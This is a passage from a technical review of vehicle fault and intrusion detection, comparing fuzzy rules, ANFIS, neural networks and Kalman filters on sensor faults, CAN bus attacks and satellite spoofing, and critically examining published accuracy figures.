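Suppose the degree of "persistent" rises from 0 to 1 over two seconds. A residual that has stayed at 1.1 metres per second for 0.6 seconds is large to a degree of 0.6 and persistent to a degree of 0.3. The usual fuzzy version of AND takes the smaller degree, so the alarm has a strength of 0.3.

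If the car warns its driver when the strength reaches 0.5, however, two ordinary thresholds would raise the same alarm at the same time. The strength is the smaller of the two degrees, so it reaches 0.5 as soon as both degrees have, which happens when the residual is at least 1.0 metre per second and has lasted at least one second. The degrees matter only if the car responds differently to different strengths, for instance by increasing its following distance a little at 0.3 and a lot at 0.8.

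Some systems multiply the degrees instead, so strong evidence of one kind can make up for weak evidence of another. A fully large residual then triggers the alarm after one second, while one that is large to a degree of 0.7 takes 1.4 seconds. CUSUM also responds sooner to larger residuals, because they increase its sum faster, and it doesn't need membership functions.

Li, Frey and Gauterin (2023), in *Evaluation of Different Fault Diagnosis Methods and Their Applications in Vehicle Systems*, wrote fuzzy rules for a reduced-scale electric test vehicle. Six sensors supply eight residuals, two of them from a Kalman filter. Membership functions sort each residual into "decrease", "zero" and "increase", with limits the researchers chose from simulations. The output is a code for each sensor: 1 for a positive offset, 0 for no fault, −1 for a negative offset and −2 for a total loss of signal.

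In Li and colleagues' worked example, the left rear wheel-speed sensor has a residual of −0.5, which counts as "zero" to a degree of 0.75 and "decrease" to a degree of 0.25. The steering residual is fully "zero". One rule therefore supports "no fault" with a strength of 0.75, and another supports "negative offset" with a strength of 0.25. The system chooses the strongest result and reports no fault. They describe the 0.75 as the probability that the sensor is healthy, but the calculation does not measure how often such sensors fail.

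Choosing the strongest result discards the weaker one, so a plain threshold where the two membership functions cross would again give the same answer. Averaging the codes instead could hide a fault, because equal support for a positive and a negative offset would average to 0, the code for a healthy sensor.

For the motors, averaging makes sense because the output measures severity. In a simulated double lane change, a steering motor dropped to half its torque after 23 seconds. The rules took 0.6 seconds to output 0.5, which indicates a fault of medium severity. The delay arose because the manoeuvre needed little steering torque at that moment, so the fault hardly affected the car. Here the degrees give a useful estimate of how much steering remains, which a single alarm threshold does not. The sensor rules detected all six faults in a simulated drive round a circle of 24-metre radius, but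 the driving was steady and each fault affected one sensor at a time.

A fixed definition of "large" has the same weakness as a fixed threshold, because residuals grow when the car turns hard or brakes. In a General Motors patent application, Salman and Quet describe membership functions that change depending on whether driving is steady or changing suddenly, and whether the car's motion is nearly linear or strongly nonlinear. A residual that counts as large on a straight road may then count as ordinary in a fast bend.

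Degrees of membership can also describe how a car is being driven. Pous, Gruyer and Gingras, in *Fault Detection Architecture for Proprioceptive Sensors based on a Multi Model Approach*, divide driving into four modes according to whether the car is changing direction and whether it is changing speed. Each sensor's data give a degree of membership in every mode. If the wheel-speed data fit straight driving to a degree of 0.9 and the yaw-rate data only to 0.2, one of the sensors is probably wrong. Degrees suit this comparison because a car entering a gentle bend is partly in two modes, and a sharp boundary between them could place the readings of two healthy sensors in different modes.

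### Rules that a program learns

Writing rules takes time and expertise, and the choice of membership functions strongly affects the result. An adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system (ANFIS) adjusts the rules to fit recorded data. It arranges the calculation in five layers, like a small neural network. For two inputs x and y, they work as follows:

1. The first layer calculates degrees of membership, often with a bell-shaped curve, μ(x) = 1 / (1 + |(x − c)/a|²ᵇ). The parameter c sets the centre of the curve, a its width and b its steepness.
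2. The second multiplies the degrees in each rule to get the rule's strength, wᵢ.
3. The third divides each strength by the total, so that the shares add up to 1.
4. The fourth multiplies each share by the rule's own output, fᵢ = pᵢx + qᵢy + rᵢ.
5. The fifth adds the results.

A residual that is large to degree 0.6 and persistent to degree 0.3 is therefore small to degree 0.4 and brief to degree 0.7. One rule outputs 1, meaning a fault, if the residual is large and persistent, and another outputs 0 if it is small and brief. The rules' strengths are 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Their shares of the total strength are 0.39 and 0.61, so the final output is 0.39 × 1 + 0.61 × 0 = 0.39.

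Training compares such outputs with the correct labels. While the membership curves stay fixed, the output depends linearly on p, q and r, so the program can find their best values directly by least squares. It then adjusts the curves slightly to reduce the error and repeats both steps. If the residual in the example came from a faulty sensor, training would tend to move the curves so that the residual counted more strongly as "large" and "persistent".

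A fuzzy system can need too many rules. Li and colleagues also trained an ANFIS on their eight residuals, and with three descriptions for each residual, covering every combination would take 3⁸ = 6,561 rules. They instead used subtractive clustering, which finds groups of similar readings and creates a rule for each group. With seven membership functions, the average training error was 1.056, which is more than the gap between neighbouring fault codes. It fell to 0.027 with 26 functions. These errors were measured on the training data, so they don't show how well the detector handles new driving.

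The trained system recognised two simultaneous faults, a negative offset in a wheel-speed sensor and a positive one in the yaw-rate sensor, a case the hand-written rules did not cover. But it reports every diagnosis as a single number, using arbitrary codes such as 20 for this pair of faults and 12 for a dead wheel-speed sensor. An output that rises gradually from 0 to 20 would pass through 12 and briefly indicate the wrong fault. A separate output for each kind of fault would avoid this.

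Learning also makes the rules harder to read. One of the study's trained systems had 52 membership functions, and a curve fitted to a cluster of data may not correspond to a word such as "large". Li and colleagues therefore rate the hand-written rules as traceable and ANFIS as mixed.

### High scores on attack data

ANFIS has been used on the CAN bus since at least 2017. That year, *Research on CAN Network Security Aspects and Intrusion Detection Design* combined it with a database of message features to detect five kinds of attack: flooding the bus, and spoofing, dropping, replaying or modifying messages. The experiment took place in a real electric vehicle environment, with the attacks and most of the detector running in an emulated gateway.

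A more recent study, *Electric Vehicles CAN Bus Cyber Attacks Detection Using Adaptive Neuro Fuzzy Inference* (2025), tests two versions of ANFIS on denial of service and impersonation, in which an attacker sends messages in another unit's name. One version forms its rules by subtractive clustering and the other by fuzzy c-means, which lets each data point belong partly to several clusters. Both versions reach 99.6% accuracy, and the study reports true positive and true negative rates above 99.8%.

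These figures are slightly inconsistent. With two classes, attack and normal, accuracy is an average of the true positive and true negative rates, weighted by how common each class is, so it cannot be 99.6% if both rates exceed 99.8%. The study may have averaged differently over several classes or test runs, which would explain the gap without changing the overall conclusion. But even a false positive rate of 0.2% would produce four false alarms a second on a bus that carries 2,000 messages a second.

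Al Isawi's master's thesis, *Electric Vehicles CAN Bus Cyber-Attacks Detection* (2023), introduced the same two versions and compared them with other learned detectors. ANFIS was more accurate than the standard machine-learning methods and the deep neural networks, and it ran faster than the deep networks. This is useful evidence for ANFIS as a compact classifier, but the attacks may be easy to recognise by simpler means. According to *V-SOC4AS*, a paper on monitoring vehicles for attacks, most datasets simulate denial of service with messages whose identifier is zero, the value with the highest priority. If no healthy unit uses that identifier, a one-line check for it can detect the attack.

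ANFIS has also produced good results on radio networks between vehicles. *DDoS attack detection in intelligent transport systems using adaptive neuro-fuzzy inference system* (Usha, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.3% accuracy for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a network together. Its system outperformed a support vector machine, a convolutional neural network and two methods that combine decision trees. *Adaptive Neuro-Fuzzy Inference System And Particle Swarm Optimization* reports 99.55% accuracy in a network simulation but a precision of 92.80%, so about 7 in 100 alarms were false. The study's other rates imply that roughly 4% of the test cases were attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been about 96% accurate.

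The highest reported accuracy, 99.99%, comes from a study of car-following, *Efficient And Effective Anomaly Detection In Autonomous Vehicles* (Quran, 2024), which used fuzzy logic to produce driving data and a separate method to detect anomalies. Quran tuned a fuzzy controller with two inputs and one output, used its data to train ANFIS controllers, and tested how they responded to steps, waves and random signals. One of these controllers generated the driving data, to which Quran added artificial false readings. The detector was an ensemble, a combination of classifiers, that used gradient boosting, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of those before it.

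The 99.99% is therefore a result for the ensemble, not for fuzzy detection. The data also came from one simulated controller, with false values that the researcher designed. An ensemble can learn that controller's behavior very precisely, but human drivers or a different cruise control would be less regular.

An older result is also hard to assign to one technique. In *Car Hacking Identification through Fuzzy Logic Algorithms*, Martinelli, Mercaldo and colleagues (2017) tested several fuzzy classifiers on four types of attack on the CAN bus and reported a precision between 0.85 and 1 for one they call "fuzzy NN". At the lower figure, 15 of every 100 alarms were false, and precision does not measure how many attacks the algorithm missed. "NN" could stand for a neural network or for nearest neighbour, a method that classifies a message by the most similar messages in its training data. The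 second reading is plausible but unconfirmed, so the result should not count as evidence for ANFIS.

"Fuzzy attack" is another ambiguous term in this literature. It refers to fuzzing, not fuzzy logic. In such an attack, as *V-SOC4AS* explains, both the identifier and the data of each message are random. *Review of the Security of Backward-Compatible Automotive Inter-ECU Communication* (2019) lists it as a type of CAN attack, alongside denial of service and false gear and engine-speed messages. Dennyson and Jothikumar (2025), in *Securing Automotive Networks from DoS and Fuzzy Attacks with Optimized LSTM Models*, detect these attacks with a neural network that has a memory for sequences. A search for fuzzy methods will find many papers of this kind.

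### What the fuzziness itself contributes

The Takagi-Sugeno observers have the clearest advantage. A single set of matrix inequalities covers every speed in the chosen range, and the resulting guarantee is valuable for a car that must work at both 10 and 30 metres per second. However, the guarantee applies only to the model, so it does not cover worn tyres or ice unless the designer includes them. It also holds only while the car stays within the chosen limits. In a skid, the sideways speed could exceed the 1.5 metres per second that the 2026 design allows.

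An extended Kalman filter also adapts to speed, because it recalculates its model at every step, but it lacks the same guarantee. The 2026 study does not compare the two. A fair test would run both on the same drives with realistic sensor noise and measure how soon each detects a fault at the same false positive rate.

The main benefit of hand-written fuzzy rules is that people can read them. If the car reports a steering fault, an engineer can see which rule fired and which residuals triggered it. Ordinary rules with sharp thresholds are just as readable, though, and Li and colleagues rate the two methods equally for traceability. They credit fuzzy logic with identifying the type and severity of a fault, which their plain rules could not do. But part of that difference comes from how they wrote the plain rules, since a plain rule could use the sign of a residual to tell a positive offset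 from a negative one.

Li and colleagues compared five methods on sixteen features, including the need for experts and for training data, but deliberately left out accuracy. They argue that any method can become accurate with enough data and modelling effort. This is a reasonable objection to ranking methods by a single score, but the comparison does not show whether fuzzy rules detect anything that well-chosen thresholds would miss.

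ANFIS has mostly been compared with other learned classifiers, so its comparisons have a similar gap. The 2019 review describes several detectors that only check how often messages appear on the CAN bus. A denial-of-service attack that floods the bus changes this frequency immediately, so a frequency check is an obvious baseline for ANFIS on such attacks. If the check did equally well, the extra training for ANFIS would be hard to justify for those attacks. Impersonation attacks would better test what the learned rules add, because an attacker can imitate the normal timing.

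The studies also differ in whether they tested faults or attacks. Pan, Hu and Wang and their colleagues tested their observers on actuator faults, and Li and colleagues tested both of their fuzzy systems on simulated faults. The CAN and radio studies used attacks, while Quran added false readings without simulating a particular cause. None of the studies reports testing whether a single fuzzy detector could tell a fault from an attack. If a failed sensor and a false message produce the same residual, no choice of membership functions can separate them, even though a rule could in principle give "fault" a strength of 0.6 and "attack" a strength of 0.4.

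## How do neural networks detect anomalies in vehicle data?

Unlike ANFIS, which adjusts fuzzy rules to fit recorded data, most neural networks use no explicit rules. They consist of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The weights start random, so the first outputs are meaningless. A training program compares each output with the desired one, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network may reproduce patterns that nobody programmed into it, such as how a car's wheel speeds differ in a bend.

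### Classifier, predictor or autoencoder

A network can serve as a classifier, a predictor or an autoencoder. A classifier learns from examples that people have given labels such as "normal", "spike" or "replay attack". A predictor learns from normal driving data to forecast the next reading, and the detector compares the forecast with the measurement. The difference is a residual, as with a Kalman filter, but a learned model replaces the equations of motion. An autoencoder learns to compress normal readings into a few numbers and rebuild the readings from them, and the error in the rebuilt readings is the anomaly score.

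| Use | Training data | What raises the alarm | Response to an unseen anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Labelled normal and anomalous examples | A high output for an anomalous class | Unreliable, unless it resembles a known anomaly |
| Predictor | Normal recordings | A large gap between forecast and measurement | Alarm if it breaks a learned pattern over time |
| Autoencoder | Normal recordings | A large reconstruction error | Alarm if it breaks a learned relationship |

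Predictors and autoencoders can therefore detect an anomaly that nobody anticipated, but they can also flag normal driving that is missing from the training data. If the recordings contain no emergency stops, the first real one may set off a false alarm. A classifier avoids some of these false alarms if its normal examples include emergency stops, but someone has to collect and label examples of every kind of anomaly it should detect.

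### How a CNN picks out a spike

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides a short row of weights, called a kernel, along the data. At each position, it multiplies the readings by the weights and adds the results. With the kernel (−1, 1), every output is the newer reading minus the older one. Suppose a speed sensor reads 20.0, 20.1, 22.1 and 20.2 metres per second:

−1 × 20.0 + 1 × 20.1 = 0.1
−1 × 20.1 + 1 × 22.1 = 2.0
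−1 × 22.1 + 1 × 20.2 = −1.9

The false reading is only about 10% above neighbouring readings, but it appears in the output as a change 20 times the usual size, followed by a nearly equal change in the opposite direction. A lasting offset would produce only the first change.

A second layer can use this difference. In the table, it applies the kernel (1, −1) to the first layer's outputs, replaces negative results with zero and keeps the largest value, m. The last step converts m into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(6 − 2m)).

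| Speeds (m/s) | After first kernel | After second kernel | m | Spike score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0, 20.1, 20.1, 20.2 (normal) | 0.1, 0.0, 0.1 | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| 20.0, 20.1, 22.1, 22.2 (offset) | 0.1, 2.0, 0.1 | −1.9, 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| 20.0, 20.1, 22.1, 20.2 (spike) | 0.1, 2.0, −1.9 | −1.9, 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.86 |

These weights are hand-picked for illustration, whereas training would find them from labelled examples. They also miss a downward spike. If the third reading were 18.1 instead of 22.1, the score would be only 0.14. Real CNNs therefore have many kernels, and some may respond to rises and others to falls.

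A short kernel is poor at detecting drift. If the sensor's error grows by 0.05 metres per second with each reading, the drift adds only 0.05 to each output of the kernel (−1, 1), less than the ordinary changes in the example. Drift would add 1.0 to the output of a kernel that compares readings 20 steps apart, but so would gentle acceleration. To distinguish drift from acceleration, the network needs another signal, such as the accelerometer's.

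### How an LSTM detects a slow change

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. Each memory cell calculates

fₜ = σ(W_f [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_f)
iₜ = σ(W_i [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_i)
oₜ = σ(W_o [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_o)
gₜ = tanh(W_g [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_g)
cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ
hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

Here x is the new data, h the output and c the memory, while the W and b terms are learned weights. σ gives a value between 0 and 1, and tanh gives one between −1 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory remains, the input gate i sets how much of the new value g enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory affects the output. If the old memory is 0.5, f is 0.9, i is 0.2 and g is 1.0, the new memory is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.65. If o is 0.8, the output is 0.8 × tanh(0.65), or about 0.46.

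Suppose g is the part of each change in measured speed that the accelerometer does not explain. For the drifting sensor, g is 0.05 at every reading. With the input gate fully open and f at 0.9, the memory levels off at 0.5. With f at 0.99, it reaches 3.2 after ten seconds at ten readings a second. The cell then works much like CUSUM, except that training determines how quickly old evidence fades.

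A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler alternative to an LSTM. It combines the memory and output into one state, uses a single gate to balance old and new information, and has about a quarter fewer weights than an LSTM of the same size.

An LSTM predictor can have the same weakness as a Kalman filter if it forecasts a sensor's reading from that sensor's own past. Once an offset fills the recent data, the network may forecast the next false reading accurately, and the residual shrinks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Catch You if Pay Attention*, note that a gradual attack may run for a long time before the alarm, so data from just before the alarm is also unreliable. They estimate when an attack began from sudden changes in the network's attention weights, which control how much each past reading counts. They tested this mainly on simulated drones and other simulated machines, not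 cars.

Lebaku, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity-Focused Anomaly Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning*, trained an LSTM predictor on the normal positions of ten simulated cars in a single lane. The detector adds up the absolute forecast errors for all the cars over several future steps and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. They report an R² of 0.9998, where 1 means perfect forecasts.

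An R² of 0.9998 is less impressive than it sounds because R² measures forecast errors relative to the overall spread of the data, and these cars travelled along a 30-kilometre road. If their positions were spread evenly along it, the typical error could still be about 120 metres. The reported mean absolute error is 82, presumably in metres, which is far too large for checking the gap between two cars. The threshold is a 95th percentile, and if it comes from errors on normal data, 5% of normal forecasts will exceed it. With one forecast a second, that is a false alarm every 20 seconds on average.

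### How an autoencoder checks a relationship

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which reduces the readings to a shorter code, and a decoder, which tries to recover the readings from that code. A very simple autoencoder could take three measurements of a car's speed, average them, and use the average as the reconstruction of each measurement.

If the sensors read 20.1, 19.9 and 20.0 metres per second, the code is 20.0 and the squared errors add up to 0.02. If the third sensor falsely reads 23.0, the code becomes 21.0. The errors are −0.9, −1.1 and 2.0, and their squares add up to 6.02, about 300 times as much. Detecting the false reading requires no earlier examples of false readings, because this sum depends only on how well the readings agree.

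A real autoencoder has many more weights and can learn relationships that are harder to write down, such as how steering angle, speed and yaw rate vary together over several seconds. The code must still limit what the network can reproduce. If the code in this example had three numbers, the network could copy any three readings perfectly, including false ones. Jafari Naeimi, Norouzi and Abdi (2025) note in *GRAD* that an autoencoder sometimes learns to reconstruct anomalies well too, which makes them harder to distinguish from normal data.

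An autoencoder can also miss false data that keep the learned relationship intact. If all three sensors read 3 metres per second too high, their readings still match and the score stays at 0.02. More training data would not remove this limitation, which Pasqualetti and colleagues also described for residual tests.

### Tests on position sensors

Studies of learned detectors often report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) and recall (another name for the true positive rate):

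F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Javed, Usman and colleagues (2020) presented an influential early design in *Anomaly Detection in Automated Vehicles Using Multistage Attention-based Convolutional Neural Network*. It combined a CNN with an LSTM and used attention to give some parts of the data more weight. It improved the F1 score over earlier methods by up to 2.54% for single types of anomaly and up to 3.24% for mixtures.

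The detector of Jafari Naeimi and colleagues uses a smaller network and does part of the work with ordinary statistics. A moving average follows the satellite position, giving recent readings more weight:

averageₜ = α × readingₜ + (1 − α) × averageₜ₋₁

A reading counts as an outlier if it falls outside a band around the average. The width of the band depends on how much the average has varied recently. When the program finds an outlier, it lowers α so that the next false reading has less influence. It also calculates the slope, scatter and range of recent readings over windows of different lengths. A GRU network with layers of 32 and 16 units then uses these values to classify each reading.

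The detector was tested on positions recorded once a second by vehicles in Anthem, Arizona, and on data from a drone in Zurich, with artificial noise and jumps added. On the road data, precision was 96.57% and recall 98.35%, for an F1 score of 97.45%. On the drone data, the moving-average band alone scored 82% and the full detector 97.10%, so the extra statistics and the network greatly improved detection.

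The detector also wrongly flagged 0.89% of normal readings in the road data. At one reading a second, that is about 32 false alarms an hour. Sudden jumps that last are particularly hard to detect from the slopes and scatter, because the window soon contains only shifted positions and the trend looks normal again. The moving-average band helps by catching the jump as it happens.

The study also compares its F1 scores with those of earlier methods. These are some of the results, in per cent:

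| Added error | Kalman filter | CNN | CNN and LSTM with attention | Moving average and GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest single spike | 48.5 | 66.0 | 70.2 | 75.2 |
| Largest single spike | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Small offset lasting 10 readings | 86.9 | 86.8 | 90.6 | 98.8 |
| Shallow drift lasting 20 readings | 86.7 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 98.3 |

The networks have the clearest advantage for drifts and small spikes, while a Kalman filter is enough for very large spikes. The last column needs more caution. Jafari Naeimi and colleagues attribute the other scores to earlier studies. If they copied those scores rather than running each method on their own data, part of the difference in scores may come from testing on different data. Their detector's scores for offsets also barely change with size, although smaller offsets should be harder to detect.

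### Tests on the road

A network can predict a vehicle's satellite position from other sensors, so that false positions don't contaminate the forecast. In *Multimodal In-Vehicle Sensor Fusion for Cyber-Secured Autonomous Navigation*, a report from a research centre based at Clemson University, Rahman, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested this on a Toyota Camry. An LSTM with 50 cells uses acceleration, rotation and speed to predict how far the car will travel in the next second, and the detector compares this with the distance between satellite positions. A separate program classifies turns from gyroscope data and checks whether the satellite positions show the same turn.

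On recorded drives, the distance predictions had a typical error of 2 centimetres and a maximum of 6. The researchers then attacked the system during real drives by replacing the stored satellite positions with false ones. The system detected all nine attacks, three of which moved the car's apparent position to a parallel road and six of which made it appear to turn the wrong way at a junction.

The report's summary gives an accuracy of 97.3% and emphasises slow-drift spoofing, in which the false position gradually moves away from the true one. But the results chapter describes only the nine shifts and wrong turns and does not explain the 97.3%. Rahman and colleagues worked out how an attacker could generate satellite signals for a slow drift but did not report testing the detector against one.

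A slow sideways drift could be much harder to detect. Suppose the car travels at 11.18 metres per second, the speed the researchers assumed for their false routes, and its false position moves sideways at 0.5 metres per second. The apparent distance covered in a second is then

√(11.18² + 0.5²) ≈ 11.19 metres

The difference is 1.1 centimetres, less than the network's typical error. After seven seconds, the position would be wrong by 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane. The apparent direction of travel would change by less than 3 degrees, probably too little for the other check to detect a turn. A drift of the same size along the road would be obvious, because it would change the distance by 50 centimetres a second.

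The set-up also left the other sensor data intact. A real radio attack might falsify the speed along with the position, because the speed came from a unit that combines satellite and motion data. A wheel-speed sensor would be a more independent check.

A Kalman filter can predict more accurately than an LSTM. In another of the report's experiments, the car tracked its position along a known route without satellite positions. The average error was 3.4 metres with a Kalman filter and 6.2 metres with an LSTM, even though both received regular corrections at landmarks.

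### A monitor for steering and throttle commands

*AI-Enabled Low-Level Signal Anomaly Detection in Virtualized Electronic Architectures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies an LSTM classifier to steering and throttle commands and their rates of change, instead of to sensor readings. The network must detect errors in the vehicle's estimated position indirectly, from how the controller reacts to them. The labels are "warning" for a position error above 1 metre and "error" for one above 1.5 metres.

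The researchers simulated 400 overtaking manoeuvres with a model of an autonomous shuttle, using 320 for training and 80 for validation. The network correctly labelled 98.63% of the "error" moments, with a false-alarm rate of 0.032%. When it detected that the position error had crossed the 1.5-metre threshold, it took 0.04 seconds on average.

The network did much worse on the "warning" class. The validation data contained 40,854 normal moments, 1,169 errors and only 14 warnings, and the network recognised two of the warnings. This failure barely affects the overall accuracy of about 99.9% because most of the moments were normal, and labelling everything normal would score 97.2%. An early warning would give the car more time to respond, but 14 examples are too few to show whether the network can provide one.

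The commands also contain little information about some errors. A sudden position error makes the controller steer sharply, but a slow drift could lead to small corrections that look like ordinary driving. According to the study, the network may also miss faults that were not in its training data. The study proposes combining the network with fixed rules, such as one against braking and accelerating at the same time, but tested only the network.

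### What changes on the CAN bus

A detector on the CAN bus can use each message's identifier, arrival time and payload, which holds up to eight bytes of data. Manufacturers usually keep the file that explains the payloads secret, so researchers may not know which bits represent, for example, speed or window position.

*A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (Althunayyan, Javed and Rana, 2025) reviewed 85 papers on this problem. Some detectors use only message identifiers. One, by Song, Woo and Kim, arranges the bits of consecutive identifiers in a 29-by-29 grid, which a convolutional neural network (CNN) processes like a small image. Injected messages disturb the usual order of identifiers and change the pattern in the grid. This method requires no knowledge of the payloads, but it cannot detect a false speed in a message whose identifier appears in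 its normal place.

Detectors can also check message timing. If a control unit sends a message every 10 milliseconds and an attacker adds a forged copy halfway between each pair, the interval drops to 5 milliseconds. Guidry and colleagues used each identifier's average frequency and the length and regularity of its intervals to train a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data. But in a masquerade attack, the attacker silences the real unit and sends false messages at the correct times. The identifiers and intervals then look normal, so the detector must check the payloads.

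Payload detectors often work by prediction. In a method by Mansourian and colleagues, an LSTM predicts a unit's next payload from previous ones, and a second program checks whether the error is large enough to suggest an attack. Other detectors count how many bits change between consecutive payloads. This doesn't require decoding the payloads, but it measures physical change only crudely. For example, when a counter goes from 7 to 8, all four bits flip (0111 to 1000).

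Many payload detectors use a separate network for each identifier, which simplifies training but misses relationships between messages. If the wheel speed and engine speed each follow a plausible pattern, separate networks may classify both as normal even when the combination is impossible in the current gear. CANet, by Hanselmann and colleagues, addresses this by combining the outputs of a separate LSTM for each identifier in a shared autoencoder.

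Detecting replayed messages also requires a sequence, because each one is a copy of a genuine message. Nguyen and colleagues found that a network examining single messages could detect floods, random messages and spoofing but not replays, so they added a second network that processes sequences of identifiers.

### Known and unknown attacks

The survey sorts the papers by the kind of attack they aim to detect. The largest group, with 38 papers, deals with known attacks. The classifiers in these papers usually have high accuracy and few false alarms, but labelling their training data is slow and prone to error. Althunayyan and colleagues conclude that none of these classifiers can detect new attacks or variations on known ones.

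Another 27 papers try to detect unknown attacks, mostly by learning from normal traffic. Zhao and colleagues tested one such detector on two real vehicles with an attack that imitates a control unit's normal timing, clock error and voltage. The detector identified the attack from changes in the message data. However, these detectors raise more false alarms, and they usually report only "normal" or "anomalous", which doesn't help an operator choose a response to a specific attack, such as flooding the bus with messages.

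In this research, an "unknown" attack is only one that was absent from training. Many papers test the same floods, random messages and false gear or engine-speed readings that other papers use as known attacks. Results on these are weak evidence about how well a network would detect an attack designed to avoid detection, and the public datasets may also be too easy.

Eleven papers try to detect both known and unknown attacks. In an earlier design by Althunayyan and colleagues, a classifier first labels known attacks, and an LSTM autoencoder then checks the messages that the classifier considers normal. This second check can catch attacks that the classifier misses, but it also adds false alarms because it can flag normal messages that the classifier correctly passed.

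An attacker may also exploit the neural network itself. Adversarial attacks make small changes to data to produce a wrong output, and the survey found almost no CAN detectors with a defence against them. An attack is simpler when the detector ignores part of the message. One detector uses the identifier and only three of the eight payload bytes, so an attacker could change the other five without affecting its result.

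### Alarms that are hard to explain

When a Kalman filter raises an alarm, an engineer can see which measurement disagreed with the prediction and by how much. A classifier's output, however, may depend on thousands of weights with no physical meaning. This is a serious objection to using a classifier in a system that might brake or hand control back to a driver. Althunayyan and colleagues describe how false alarms and unexplained decisions can together make people distrust a detector.

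Predictors and autoencoders are somewhat easier to interpret because they have an error for each signal, but the error can be large for the wrong signals. In the autoencoder example, the two correct sensors also looked faulty, as they did with a single observer. Using several autoencoders, each leaving out one sensor, may help here too.

The survey recommends tools such as SHAP and LIME. SHAP estimates how much each input contributed to an output, and LIME approximates the network near one decision with a simpler model. They could help an engineer discover that an alarm came from the radar rather than the steering, but the engineer would still not know whether the radar was broken, under attack or correctly reporting an unusual event.

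### Can a car run the network fast enough?

Vehicle control units typically have small processors and little memory. The survey recommends that a detector process each message in less than 10 milliseconds, based on the delays that safety applications can tolerate. That limit is too long if the detector processes messages one at a time. A CAN bus can carry about 2,000 messages a second, so the detector would have to process each one in half a millisecond to keep up. It can process messages in groups, but then it has to wait for each group to fill.

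The memory a network needs depends on its number of weights. An LSTM layer with n cells and m inputs has 4n(n + m + 1) weights. The network in the Camry tests has 50 cells and nine inputs, which gives 12,000 weights, or 48 kilobytes at four bytes each. The command monitor has two layers and about 118,000 weights, or roughly 470 kilobytes. A modern vehicle computer should be able to run either network without difficulty, especially as satellite positions arrive far less often than CAN messages. The detector of Jafari Naeimi and colleagues took 0.23 milliseconds per reading, but it ran on a laptop with a graphics card.

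CAN detectors vary much more in size, from about 10 kilobytes to 94 megabytes in the survey. Storing most of a network's values as single bits instead of 32-bit numbers makes it smaller. Such a CNN by Zhang, Yan and Ma ran four times faster than the 32-bit version and used less memory. Computing time and memory use are therefore weaker objections than they once were, but researchers often leave them out of their tests. Only three of the 38 papers on known attacks report how many weights their networks have.

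### When the car or its use changes

A network trained on one car may become less accurate as that car ages. Suppose the Camry's LSTM used wheel speed, and wear had made the tyres' radius 2% smaller than in the training data. The wheels would turn faster at the same road speed, so the measured speed would be 2% too high. At 11.18 metres per second, the predicted distance would be wrong by about 22 centimetres every second, ten times the network's typical error. The alarm might sound constantly unless the threshold were much higher.

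New driving conditions or software can have the same effect. A car that has only driven in a city produces unfamiliar data on a mountain road, and a software update may add new messages to the CAN bus. Networks also transfer poorly between car models, because the same CAN identifier can mean different things in different models. Engineers also have to adapt a physical model to a different car, but they may need to update only the tyre radius, while a network may need new recordings and retraining.

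In federated learning, each car retrains a copy of the network on its own data and sends only the new weights to a server, which combines them with those from other cars. This keeps the driving data private and exposes the network to more conditions. Nine papers in the survey use it, with mixed results. In one, accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower than when the network was trained on all the data in one place. In another, which adapted the shared network to each participant, the F1 score was 4% higher than with the comparison methods. Most of the studies gave each simulated car a similar mix of data, which avoids much of the difficulty of combining data from cars used in different ways, such as a city taxi and a motorway commuter's car.

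Lin and colleagues instead update the detector while the car is driving, using the network's own classifications as labels for the new data. If the network wrongly classifies an attack as normal, the update trains it to classify similar attacks as normal too. An attacker could exploit this by starting with changes too small to detect and increasing them gradually. It would be safer for engineers to check the new recordings and test the updated network before installing it, although the detector would then take longer to adapt to harmless changes such as worn tyres.

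## Do filters and learned models work better together?

An engineer can trace a Kalman filter's prediction to its equations, but the prediction is wrong wherever the equations leave something out. A neural network can learn what they omit, but may fail in conditions missing from its training data. Because these weaknesses differ, many researchers have combined the two. Some train a program to recognise which of a filter's residuals are normal. Others check the readings with a network and a filter separately, or replace the filter's equations of motion with a network. The combined detectors usually score higher than the methods their designers compare them with, but few studies measure what each part adds.

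### A learned boundary around the residuals

The 2019 study by Wang and colleagues is the most informative of these because it tested the parts separately. The detector checks the position and speed of a car that follows another under adaptive cruise control. Its extended Kalman filter, which adapts its noise levels, predicts the follower's acceleration with the Intelligent Driver Model:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]
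s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the follower's speed, s is the gap to the leader, and Δv is how much faster the follower is than the leader. The target gap s* grows with both v and Δv. The study set the maximum acceleration a to 1.0 metres per second squared and the comfortable braking rate b to 1.5 metres per second squared. It used a preferred speed v₀ of 33.75 metres per second, a minimum gap s₀ of 2 metres and a time gap T of 1 second.

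If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the model predicts no acceleration at a gap of 23.5 metres. If the leader suddenly slows by 3 metres per second, the model predicts that the follower will brake at about 3 metres per second squared, so the residual stays small if the follower does brake that hard.

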